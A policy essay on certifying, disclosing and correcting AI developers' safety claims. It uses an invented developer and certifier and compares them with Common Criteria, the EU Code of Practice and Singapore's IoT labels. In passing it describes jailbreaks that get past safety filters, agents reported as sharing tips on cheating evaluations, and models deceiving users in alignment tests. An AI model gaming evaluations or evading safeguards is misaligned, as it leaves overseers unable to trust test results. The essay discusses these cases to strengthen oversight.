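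Cedar, not Alder, has to examine the evidence and decide whether to keep, suspend, narrow or withdraw its certificate. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, has a procedure for part of this decision. When a developer changes a certified product, it can send the certification body an analysis of how the change affects security. If the effect is minor, the body extends the certificate to the new version, a step called maintenance. A major change requires re-evaluation, although the testers can reuse earlier results that still apply.

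For example, Cedar could treat a reworded refusal message as a minor change. Retraining the filter would be a major change, even if Alder only meant to make it stricter, because the certificate depends on how well the filter works.

Common Criteria maintenance covers only changes to the product. Checking whether the product resists attacks discovered since the original evaluation requires a separate reassessment. Cedar needs both procedures, since the student's method worked on a model that Alder had not changed.

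A certifier also has to carry out the checks it promises. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, told the public that it re-certified every company each year. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

An expiry date would have made these failures easier to see. If each seal had expired after a year unless TRUSTe renewed it, a missed check would have left an expired seal instead of one that still looked valid. Cedar's certificate should expire this way too, so that a delay at Cedar doesn't leave buyers with an outdated assurance.

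A detailed report needs a dated revision and a change log, because other people may already have cited its figures or reviewed its argument. METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report is a good example. METR published its original review and a version that accounted for expected corrections, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended the original to readers. It also promised another review if Anthropic's public revision contained changes that affected METR's opinion.

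Keeping both reviews preserved a criticism. In the original review, METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's "very low" risk rating based only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. A reader who saw only a corrected report might think the original evidence had been enough to support the rating.

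### Existing deadlines

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets the shortest deadlines among these mechanisms. Developers must report a serious incident to regulators by a deadline that depends on the harm, such as two days if it affects critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must also keep updating the report and retain it for at least five years. The table compares these deadlines with the commitments in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

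| Source | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Regulators |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Regulators |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | Regulators |
| EU Code | Other serious harm, such as to someone's health | 15 days | Regulators |
| Anthropic | Previous Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | The public |
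| Anthropic | Finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed | 30 days | The public |
| OpenAI | Last decision on whether to update a Model Report | 6 months | EU regulators, if it updates the report |
| OpenAI | Material change to its framework | 30 days | The public |

The student's jailbreak would not trigger any of these deadlines unless someone used it to cause serious harm. It might still call for an update to the Model Report that the Code requires. OpenAI says it will update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. Its examples include a serious incident, further training that changes the model's capabilities and new integrations that increase the risk. OpenAI completes a risk assessment before updating the report, but its framework sets no deadline for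 that assessment.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Under the first exception, a claim about misuse could remain in the report after attackers have improved enough to make it false. The second makes sense only if the old report will soon stop mattering, but customers may keep using the old model for months.

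Anthropic's schedule has a different gap, which is that safeguard failures can go unreported between Risk Reports. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic promises to record noteworthy deviations from the safeguards described, and generally to report them in the next Risk Report. A filter that failed the day after publication could therefore go unreported for up to six months. Anthropic also promises extra analyses between reports, but only when it has a significantly more capable public model or a significantly riskier internal one, not when a safeguard fails on an existing model.

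Anthropic could still publish a correction sooner. Under its policy, if a staff member reports a breach and the company finds that the breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will promptly notify its board and may also notify the public. Changing "may" to "will" and setting a deadline would remove much of the delay.

None of these deadlines requires a developer to tell its customers that a particular claim has become false. Regulators may find out within days while a company that chose the model because of the claim still relies on it.

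### OpenAI's hub and incident framework

Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes a "safety evaluations hub" that OpenAI was supposed to keep updating, because its system cards covered a model's safety only at launch.

OpenAI's current hub, *Deployment safety*, lists new system cards alongside updates to existing ones. One is an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card, dated 29 October 2026. An addendum leaves the original text intact, so readers can compare the two. But the list does not show the status of individual claims, so readers cannot tell from it whether a conclusion in an older card still holds. A link at the top of the older card, naming the changed claim, would solve this.

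System cards mainly describe how a model behaves in tests, and developers also need a way to report what it has done outside them. In September 2026, researchers and reporters drew attention to a wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used it as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI called this misalignment similar to instances it had already disclosed, and said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. OpenAI did not say when it learned of the wiki incident.

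Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying it was "past time" to define when and how to share misalignment incidents. The company promised a framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulators. A useful framework would set deadlines and specify which incidents developers must report and to whom. It would also require developers to disclose the date they first learned of an incident, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell how long they waited to report it.

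*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for the United States from nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. It considers design choices including mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses. The student's jailbreak was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A mandatory system limited to deaths or serious damage would not cover it, so Alder would need a voluntary channel or a lower threshold.

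Warnings that come before an incident belong in the same record. The Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it about the risk of its security incidents. If Alder logs every report it receives, including those it rejects, it can answer that kind of question and check whether it dismisses reports too readily.

### Whether developers have revised their reports

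In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the text of the published Mythos 5 and Fable 5 system card because the summary and a detailed section gave different ratings. The correction was not prompted by a failed safeguard.

Anthropic's August risk report contains a more important correction. In its February risk assessment, Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms affected by the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February but now considers it to have been "low" at that time.

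Anthropic deserves credit for changing an old conclusion as well as the current one. But the gap ended in April, and Anthropic didn't publish the correction until 14 August. Anyone who read the February report during those four months would have seen a rating that Anthropic later revised. In April, the company could have added a short notice to that report that it was reviewing the rating, even if it needed until August to finish.

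New findings can also affect the analysis in an older report without appearing in it. One of Anthropic's system cards has a section on how its biological test results affect the most recent risk report's analysis, but someone who reads only the risk report could miss it.

OpenAI's dated addenda and Anthropic's retrospective rating are better than silently replacing the old text. But there is no evidence in either case that the developer marked a failed claim as withdrawn in the original document. Developers seem more willing to publish a new conclusion than to label an old one as no longer reliable.

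### When to tell the public

Telling customers about a weakness can also alert attackers. If Alder announces on 7 July that uploaded files defeat its filter, people who had never thought of the method will try it before filter 9 is ready. This is a good reason to withhold the method, but a weaker reason to leave the claim marked as valid.

Alder's July notice identifies the claim under review without mentioning uploaded files. Alder can give Cedar the full details immediately and privately advise its largest customers to turn uploads off. Attackers still learn that some weakness exists, and a few may start looking for it. But they probably assume that every model has weaknesses, so they learn less from the notice than buyers, who may take a valid certificate to mean that this model has none.

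The EU Code similarly requires developers to let outside evaluators who act in good faith publish their findings within 30 business days, unless greater systemic risk justifies a longer delay. This gives developers time to fix a weakness without letting them suppress the findings indefinitely.

How long a delay is justified depends mainly on how long the repair takes and whether the method is already public. The August risk report describes a very fast repair. The Next Web reports that some contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Claude Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it in April and closed the route the same day.

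After that, secrecy did little to protect this route. Anthropic may have needed more time to look for similar flaws or investigate what the contractors had done, but that could have justified publishing an incomplete notice first and adding details later. If the method is already circulating on social media, even a short delay mostly keeps customers uninformed.

A developer could also exaggerate the danger of disclosure to avoid embarrassment. Alder should therefore record when it learned of the weakness, when it made the repair, when it told each group and why it waited. Cedar could inspect the record during the delay, and Alder could publish it after the repair.

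### Keeping a certificate without delaying repairs

Strict re-certification can make a model less safe if the developer has to wait for permission to fix it. Suppose Cedar needs three weeks to evaluate any change to the filter. Alder could install filter 9 at once and lose its certificate, or keep it by waiting three weeks, which would leave customers exposed. A developer that expects this choice may also make fewer improvements.

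Auditing every change would also be expensive. Suppose each audit costs Alder $300,000, an invented price. If Alder changed its filter every two weeks and paid for a new audit each time, it would spend about $8 million a year on one model.

The US Food and Drug Administration has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices that use AI. Under a 2022 law, it can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. For example, a company whose software reads X-rays could get advance approval to retrain it on images from new scanners, but would need a separate review to use it for a disease outside the plan.

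Alder and Cedar could agree on a plan like this:

| Change | What Alder may do |
|---|---|
| Make the filter stricter | Install it at once, mark the claim under review and finish a 500-attempt test within ten days |
| Change the wording of a refusal message | Install it and tell Cedar within a month |
| Loosen the filter or add a tool | Wait until Cedar has reviewed new tests |
| Release a new model version | Apply for a new certificate |

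The plan treats stricter and looser filters differently because delaying a stricter filter leaves an attack open, while delaying a looser one mainly inconveniences legitimate users. Alder still has to test the stricter filter, because retraining it to block one attack method could make it miss another.

Unlike X-ray software, Alder's filter faces opponents who study each update and look for a way around it. If Alder tests with the same 500 attacks every time, it may gradually build a filter that passes the test but stops few other attacks. Cedar should therefore supply some new attacks for each test and keep them secret until Alder has installed the filter.

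Scheduled reviews also need enough time. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible, but some suspicion is reasonable when a company relaxes a deadline after missing it. A six-month interval is easier to defend if a change to the model or a credible new attack can trigger a review sooner, because the scheduled review then only needs to catch problems that didn't trigger an earlier one.

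## Choosing a tier for each claim

A developer doesn't have to use the same tier for everything it publishes. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which rates connected devices such as routers, cameras and smart door locks, has combined makers' declarations with laboratory tests since October 2020. About 870 products had earned the label by mid-February 2026, according to Berita Harian's *S’pura perketat keselamatan siber ‘router’ kediaman jelang akhir 2027*.

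### Singapore's four levels

A device can earn one to four asterisks, and each level includes the requirements of those below it. The table combines the rules in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) with the application fees in the agency's *CLS(IoT) Updates*. The fees are in Singapore dollars and have applied since April 2025.

| Level | What the maker must do | What an approved laboratory does | Fee |
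|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid universal default passwords, keep the software updated, and handle reports of vulnerabilities | Reviews the maker's declaration and supporting evidence | $57 |
| 2 | Meet every mandatory requirement of ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for consumer devices | The same review | $142 |
| 3 | Consider security throughout the device's design and upkeep | Also scans the software for common errors, known vulnerabilities and malware | $633 |
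| 4 | Supply devices for testing | Also checks the declared protections on the device itself, and tries to break in | $2,347 |

At Levels 1 and 2, the laboratory and the agency read documents such as screenshots and process charts, and the agency awards the label if the documents are convincing. Nobody has to test the device. These labels are somewhere between a self-declared claim and a certified one, because an outside body has confirmed the paperwork but not the product. Energy Star officials also approved products on paper, including the petrol-powered alarm clock. Singapore's check is stricter, since the laboratory must justify its verdict on each requirement, but a maker could still describe a protection that its device lacks. A laboratory would be most likely to discover this at Level 4, where it compares the declaration with the device.

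The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore expects a Level 4 device to resist a "basic attacker", but does not claim that even a device at this level can resist every attack. Its FAQ, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme*, recommends products certified under stricter schemes, such as Common Criteria, for hospitals and factories.

A label is valid for as long as the maker supports the device with security updates, up to three years. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Certification Guide* (2021), the registration number on the label contains the expiry date. For example, a label whose number begins CSA/140328 would expire on 14 March 2028. The agency publishes separate lists of current and expired products, so a shopper can also check whether a label is genuine.

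If a product does not meet the requirements its maker declared, the agency asks the maker to fix it, or has the label reviewed or removed. The FAQ gives no deadline for the fix. The agency can also take action against a maker it catches making a false declaration.

The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but home routers must meet Level 1. *Budget 2026* (Young, 2026) reports that the government plans to raise this minimum to Level 2 by 2027, after attackers infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore in 2025. A chart from an ITU (2023) meeting appears to show that 82% of applications were for Level 1. Routers made up about half the devices in the chart, so many makers may have done only what the law required. AI developers might also stop at the lowest tier unless buyers or regulators ask for more.

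Foreign recognition gives makers one reason to seek a higher-level label. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, Germany accepts labels from Level 2 upwards, while Finland and South Korea accept them from Level 3. A maker can therefore pass one assessment and use the result in several countries.

### What would carry over to AI

An expiry date in the registration number would work just as well for an AI certificate. Buyers often copy such numbers into contracts and purchasing files, so they could see there that a certificate had expired without checking the certifier's website. They would still need the website to find out about a suspension.

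The design of the Level 4 test would also work for AI models. Every laboratory runs the same minimum tests for a type of device, which makes the results comparable. The laboratory's staff then spend at least four days attacking the device however they like, and the agency uses what they learn to revise the minimum tests. An AI certifier could try a common set of jailbreaks and then attack the model freely, so that a developer could not choose its own test or prepare for all of it.

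Makers applying for Level 4 also give the agency one device to keep, so that it can investigate if someone later reports a vulnerability. An AI developer could do the equivalent by preserving the certified model and its filters and letting the certifier run them on request. When a new jailbreak appeared, the certifier could test whether it would have worked when the certificate was issued.

A certificate that lasts three years would be valid for much too long for most claims about AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 less than three months later. A certifier could instead make each certificate valid only for specific versions of the model and its safeguards, with a limit of a few months for claims about misuse.

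AI also lacks simple requirements that reliably work. A router maker can remove a well-known weakness by no longer using the same password on every device, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, install filters and monitor accounts, and still find that someone can jailbreak the model. AI also has no equivalent of the Level 3 scan, in which a laboratory uses software to check a device's components against lists of known vulnerabilities and reports within about five working days. No tool can inspect a model's parameters and list the requests that would get past its safeguards.

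A single rating, like Singapore's row of asterisks, would hide too much about an AI model. A developer might protect its model well from theft but do little to stop jailbreaks, and an average of the two would mislead anyone who cared about only one. Singapore's levels also combine stricter requirements with stricter checking, while the AI Assurance Levels treat them separately.

Singapore has not yet tried to grade AI products in this way. In May 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government was discussing "nutrition labels" for AI products with technology companies, and that the labels might be voluntary at first (Free Malaysia Today, *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’ to AI*, 2026). IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, has published voluntary *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, which ask companies for an information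 card but set no levels and require no laboratory testing. The regulator says universal safety thresholds may be impractical because risks vary widely between applications. It wants companies to state their own safety commitments so the public can hold them to account.

### Four questions for sorting claims

A developer, buyer or regulator can choose a tier for a claim by asking four questions.

1. **Can an outsider check it?** If not, nobody can honestly certify it. The developer should publish its reasoning or make a narrower claim.
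2. **How bad is it if false?** The worse the harm, the more an independent check is worth. If a false claim would only cause inconvenience, a declaration is usually enough.
3. **How fast does it change?** An assessor who needs two months cannot keep up with a fact that changes every week. The developer can declare the current figure itself and have someone audit its records occasionally.
4. **Can its evidence be published?** If it can, readers benefit from seeing it. If it would help an attacker, an independent body has to examine it for them.

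The table applies these questions to six claims about Alder 3.1, the invented model. The numbers are also invented.

| Claim | Can an outsider check it? | How bad if false? | How fast does it change? | Can the evidence be published? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security of the weights:** "A team of professional attackers spent four weeks trying to steal the model's parameters and failed." | Yes, with access to Alder's systems | Very bad, because Alder cannot recall a stolen model | Over months | Very little of it | Certified |
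| **Dangerous biology requests:** "With its filter on, the model gives dangerous help with fewer than 1% of the requests in Cedar's test." | Yes, with suitable experts | Very bad | Within days, if someone finds a jailbreak | The method and results, but not the requests | Certified, plus detailed disclosure |
| **Cyberattack capability:** "With safeguards off, the model completed 31 of 80 hacking tasks." | Yes, with safeguards off | Bad | With each version or new tool | Most of it | Detailed disclosure |
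| **Alignment tests:** "The model deceived its user in 6 of 2,000 test scenarios." | The result, yes; whether the model has hidden aims, no | Very bad | With each version | Most of it | Detailed disclosure |
| **Incident response:** "Last month we answered 95% of misuse reports within one working day." | Yes, from Alder's records | Moderately bad | Monthly | Yes | Self-declared |
| **General safety:** "Alder 3.1 is safe." | No | As bad as the worst harm it covers | Whenever anything changes | No evidence would be enough | None |

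Alder's claim about the security of its weights is the best candidate for a certificate. A description that let readers judge Alder's defences would also help a thief, so readers need someone to inspect the defences for them. Security firms have long tested companies by trying to break in, so an assessor would not have to invent the method.

For cyberattack capability, Alder should publish an outside evaluator's results next to its own. Readers can generally believe a developer that reports a worrying skill, since it has little reason to exaggerate the danger. They should be more sceptical if the developer reports that the model is weak, because its staff may not have tried hard to get the model to perform well. Outside evaluators can catch skills that a developer's own tests miss, as they did for biology in OpenAI's November 2026 system card.

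A certifier could confirm that Alder counted its alignment results correctly. But many buyers would take the certificate to mean that the model has no hidden aims, which behavioural tests cannot establish. It is better for Alder to describe the scenarios, report the six failures and explain what it thinks caused them, while keeping some scenarios secret for later tests.

The claim about incident response hardly needs a certificate. Anyone who reports a problem knows how long they waited for an answer, so Alder would struggle to keep a large exaggeration hidden. An auditor who already visits once a year for another reason could check a sample of the records.

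Alder should not make the general claim. "Safe" covers every harm, user and setting, and no certifier could write a standard for it. If Alder wants a claim for its launch post, it can choose one of the other five.

### A claim that needs two tiers

The biology claim needs a certificate because Alder cannot publish the test requests, but the certificate alone could mislead. Suppose Cedar, the invented certifier, sends 1,000 secret requests to Alder 3.1 and gets dangerous help twice. The rate of dangerous help is 0.2%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7%. Cedar's standard allows up to 1%, so Cedar issues the certificate.

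Alder's system card also shows that 700 of the requests were plain questions and 300 used known jailbreaks. Both failures were among the 300. The measured failure rate with a jailbreak is therefore 0.7%, with an upper limit of about 2.4%. The certificate is accurate, but the test does not rule out a failure rate above 1% for the people who most want dangerous help.

The certificate may be enough for a university mainly worried about careless students, but a government agency worried about terrorists needs the breakdown. Alder can publish the breakdown without revealing any of the requests. It can also publish the testers' qualifications and the number of harmless biology questions the filter blocked by mistake.

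### Comparing the tiers

| | Certified claim | Self-declared claim | Detailed disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High: perhaps $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit of a frontier developer | Little beyond the cost of any test | Staff time to document the tests and reasoning |
| Delay | Weeks or months | Almost none | Some, though staff can write while they test |
| Credibility | High if the assessor is independent and has good access | Low, unless others can easily catch a false claim | Moderate: experts can find weak reasoning but may have to trust the data |
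| Detail | Usually a verdict and its scope | Usually a sentence or two | Methods, results and limits |
| Ease of correction | Slower, because the certifier has to decide | Very easy, but also easy to change unnoticed | Fairly easy, with a dated revision |
| Burden on small developers | Heavy | Light | Moderate, and lighter with a good template |

The burden on small developers is the hardest of these problems to solve. A $300,000 audit would cost a company with $2 million in annual revenue 15% of that revenue, while a large competitor would barely notice the expense. Singapore reduced this burden by keeping the lower levels of its scheme cheap. The agency told Cybersecurity Magazine, in an interview that touched on smaller manufacturers, that it designed the scheme to suit a wide range of companies without stifling innovation.

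The application fee is only part of what a maker pays. In April 2025, the agency cut its fee by about two-thirds for Level 2 and by about 40% for Levels 3 and 4. But it also began requiring makers to hire a laboratory to review their declarations at Levels 1 and 2, so some may pay more in total than before.

A small company that builds on a larger developer's model could save money by relying on the developer's certificate for the parts it has not changed. For example, a company that offers a medical chatbot through Alder's servers has no copy of the weights to protect, so it could refer to Alder's certificate for their security. If it had fine-tuned the model, it could not rely on that certificate for claims about what the model refuses to do.

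Exempting small developers from audits makes sense for claims about things like incident response times, but much less for claims about how a model handles dangerous biology requests, since a weapon built with a small company's model is just as deadly. Illinois's audit duty applies only to developers with revenues above $500 million. A company with revenues of $400 million would be exempt even if its model were as capable as its largest competitor's. Public funding for audits of the most dangerous capabilities would be a better way to help such companies than an exemption.

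### Certifying early or letting practice mature

*Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. The best argument for its position is that good auditing can develop only through actual audits. METR had no established standard to follow when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but it still found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Auditors also need training, secure places to work and rules for access, which could take years to arrange, so governments that wait for a mature science of testing may then have nobody to apply it.

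If an early audit is not thorough, the auditor can state that it had limited access and largely trusted the company's statements, as the lowest AI Assurance Level allows. A buyer who reads this qualification would know more than before.

Holden Karnofsky made an earlier case for patience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He favoured commitments that would require a developer to put specified protections in place if its model gained a specified dangerous capability, delaying its work if necessary. He saw the first such policies as early attempts that companies would improve with experience, and thought this experience could inform later regulation. He was not writing mainly about certificates, and he did not think voluntary commitments would be enough in the long run. He has since joined Anthropic, a company that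 a certifier would assess.

His reasoning also applies to certification. A certifier has to choose a test, and companies will then train staff, write contracts and advertise around it. If the test turns out to be poor, many people will have reasons to keep it. The certificate may also discourage buyers from looking for better evidence. A bad test in a system card does less damage, because the developer can replace it in the next card without anyone's permission.

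Both sides want outsiders to check developers' claims eventually. They disagree about whether early certificates would help testing improve or hold it back, and about how much harm could happen in the meantime. The argument for waiting is weaker than it was in 2024 because a two-year delay now carries more risk. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High.

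Singapore's experience mildly supports starting early. The agency launched its label in 2020 and rewrote the requirements for Levels 2 and 3 two years later, so the first version did not become permanent. But a maker that earned Level 2 in September 2022 could have held its label until September 2025, unless the agency made it qualify again. For most of that time, two routers with the same two asterisks could have met different requirements. This is a smaller problem, and a certifier can avoid it by printing the edition of the standard next to the result.

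The two positions are easier to reconcile claim by claim. Certifiers could start now with the security of model weights, where the methods are fairly mature. They could also certify that a model refuses dangerous biology requests, if the certificates expire within months and the standard changes as jailbreaks improve. Karnofsky's patience is the better policy for alignment, because a certificate issued today would imply knowledge that nobody has.

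### How people read AI labels

Any of these schemes could fail if people misunderstand the label. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly engineers and other technical staff, for a study of AI labels. They showed each person two prototype labels for image classifiers, based on European energy labels. They then showed them other descriptions of one of the classifiers, including a research paper, a model card and a blog article.

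The interviewees liked the simplicity of the labels. One said the label helped him decide immediately. Another compared it to shopping for a washing machine and called it very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". Some misunderstood parts of the labels, and their trust depended partly on who issued them. The labels also made several people pay more attention to energy use. A safety label could have a similar effect, so one that showed only a jailbreak rate might lead buyers to neglect the security of the weights.

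Sixteen interviews can show possible reactions but not how common they are. Fischer and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and social media, and five of the interviewees had worked with at least one of the researchers. Everyone who applied had some understanding of AI. The general public may read labels quite differently.

Larger studies have produced mixed results. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. They found that a certification label increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy, but that worries about a model's performance were harder to address. By contrast, an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, which Fischer and colleagues cite, found no evidence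 that labels increased trust. The results may differ because labels matter most for systems people already consider moderately trustworthy, and make little difference to those they strongly trust or distrust.

These studies provide little evidence on whether a certificate raises trust in things it doesn't cover. Scharowski and colleagues measured trust in the AI as a whole, so their survey cannot distinguish justified trust in the certified features from unjustified trust in everything else. TRUSTe's privacy seal suggests that such unjustified trust is a real danger, since many visitors probably took the seal to mean that a website was safe.

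Researchers could test whether a certificate raises trust in things it does not cover. They could show half of a group a certificate that covers only the security of a model's weights, then ask everyone whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. If 50% of those without the certificate and 60% of those with it expected the model to refuse, the certificate would have raised trust beyond what it covers. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 400 people in each half.

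There is also little evidence about which format works best. *Rapid evidence assessment IoT security* (2018), a review of security labels for connected devices published by the UK government, describes three formats: labels that list information, seals of approval and graded scales. It notes that it was not well understood which would have the most effect. Before introducing an AI label, officials should therefore test it on ordinary buyers, asking what they think it covers as well as whether they like it.

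### A layered format

A developer can serve readers with different needs by presenting each claim in layers. IMDA suggests something similar for chatbots. When someone first uses a chatbot, the company would show a short safety statement with a link to an information card covering what the chatbot can be used for, how reliable and safe it is, how the company uses people's data, and how to report a problem. Each part should contain at least one specific statement that users can act on, not just a general assurance such as "We take safety seriously."

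IMDA leaves companies to decide how much to disclose beyond that minimum. For claims about safety, a developer should also show whether the claim is still valid and who checked it. Alder's biology claim might look like this:

| Layer | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Short statement | "Alder 3.1 refuses most requests for dangerous help with biology. Some people may still find a way around its safeguards." |
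| Status and checker | "Valid until 13 September 2026. Cedar tested Alder 3.1 with biology filter 5 on, in English. Certificate CEDAR/130926/0031." |
| Link to the evidence | "Read how Cedar chose the requests, what the model did and what the test did not cover." |

A member of the public may read only the first line, so that line has to include the most important limit. If Alder moved the warning about workarounds to the system card, the short statement would be more appealing but less accurate. A purchasing officer needs the second layer to confirm that the hospital is buying the same version with the same filter. A researcher can follow the link to the 700 plain questions and 300 jailbreaks.

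The status should come directly from the claim record, so that a suspension appears everywhere at once. If Cedar suspends the certificate, the short statement should also change, for example to "We are re-examining how well Alder 3.1 refuses dangerous biology requests." Otherwise, readers who never look at the second layer would still see the old assurance.

Companies that build products on Alder 3.1 should show the same status to their own users, along with any changes they have made. A tutoring company that turns off the biology filter so students can ask about viruses cannot display Cedar's certificate, because Cedar tested the model with the filter on. The company would have to test its own version and write a new statement, which could be a dated, self-declared claim until it could afford an assessor.
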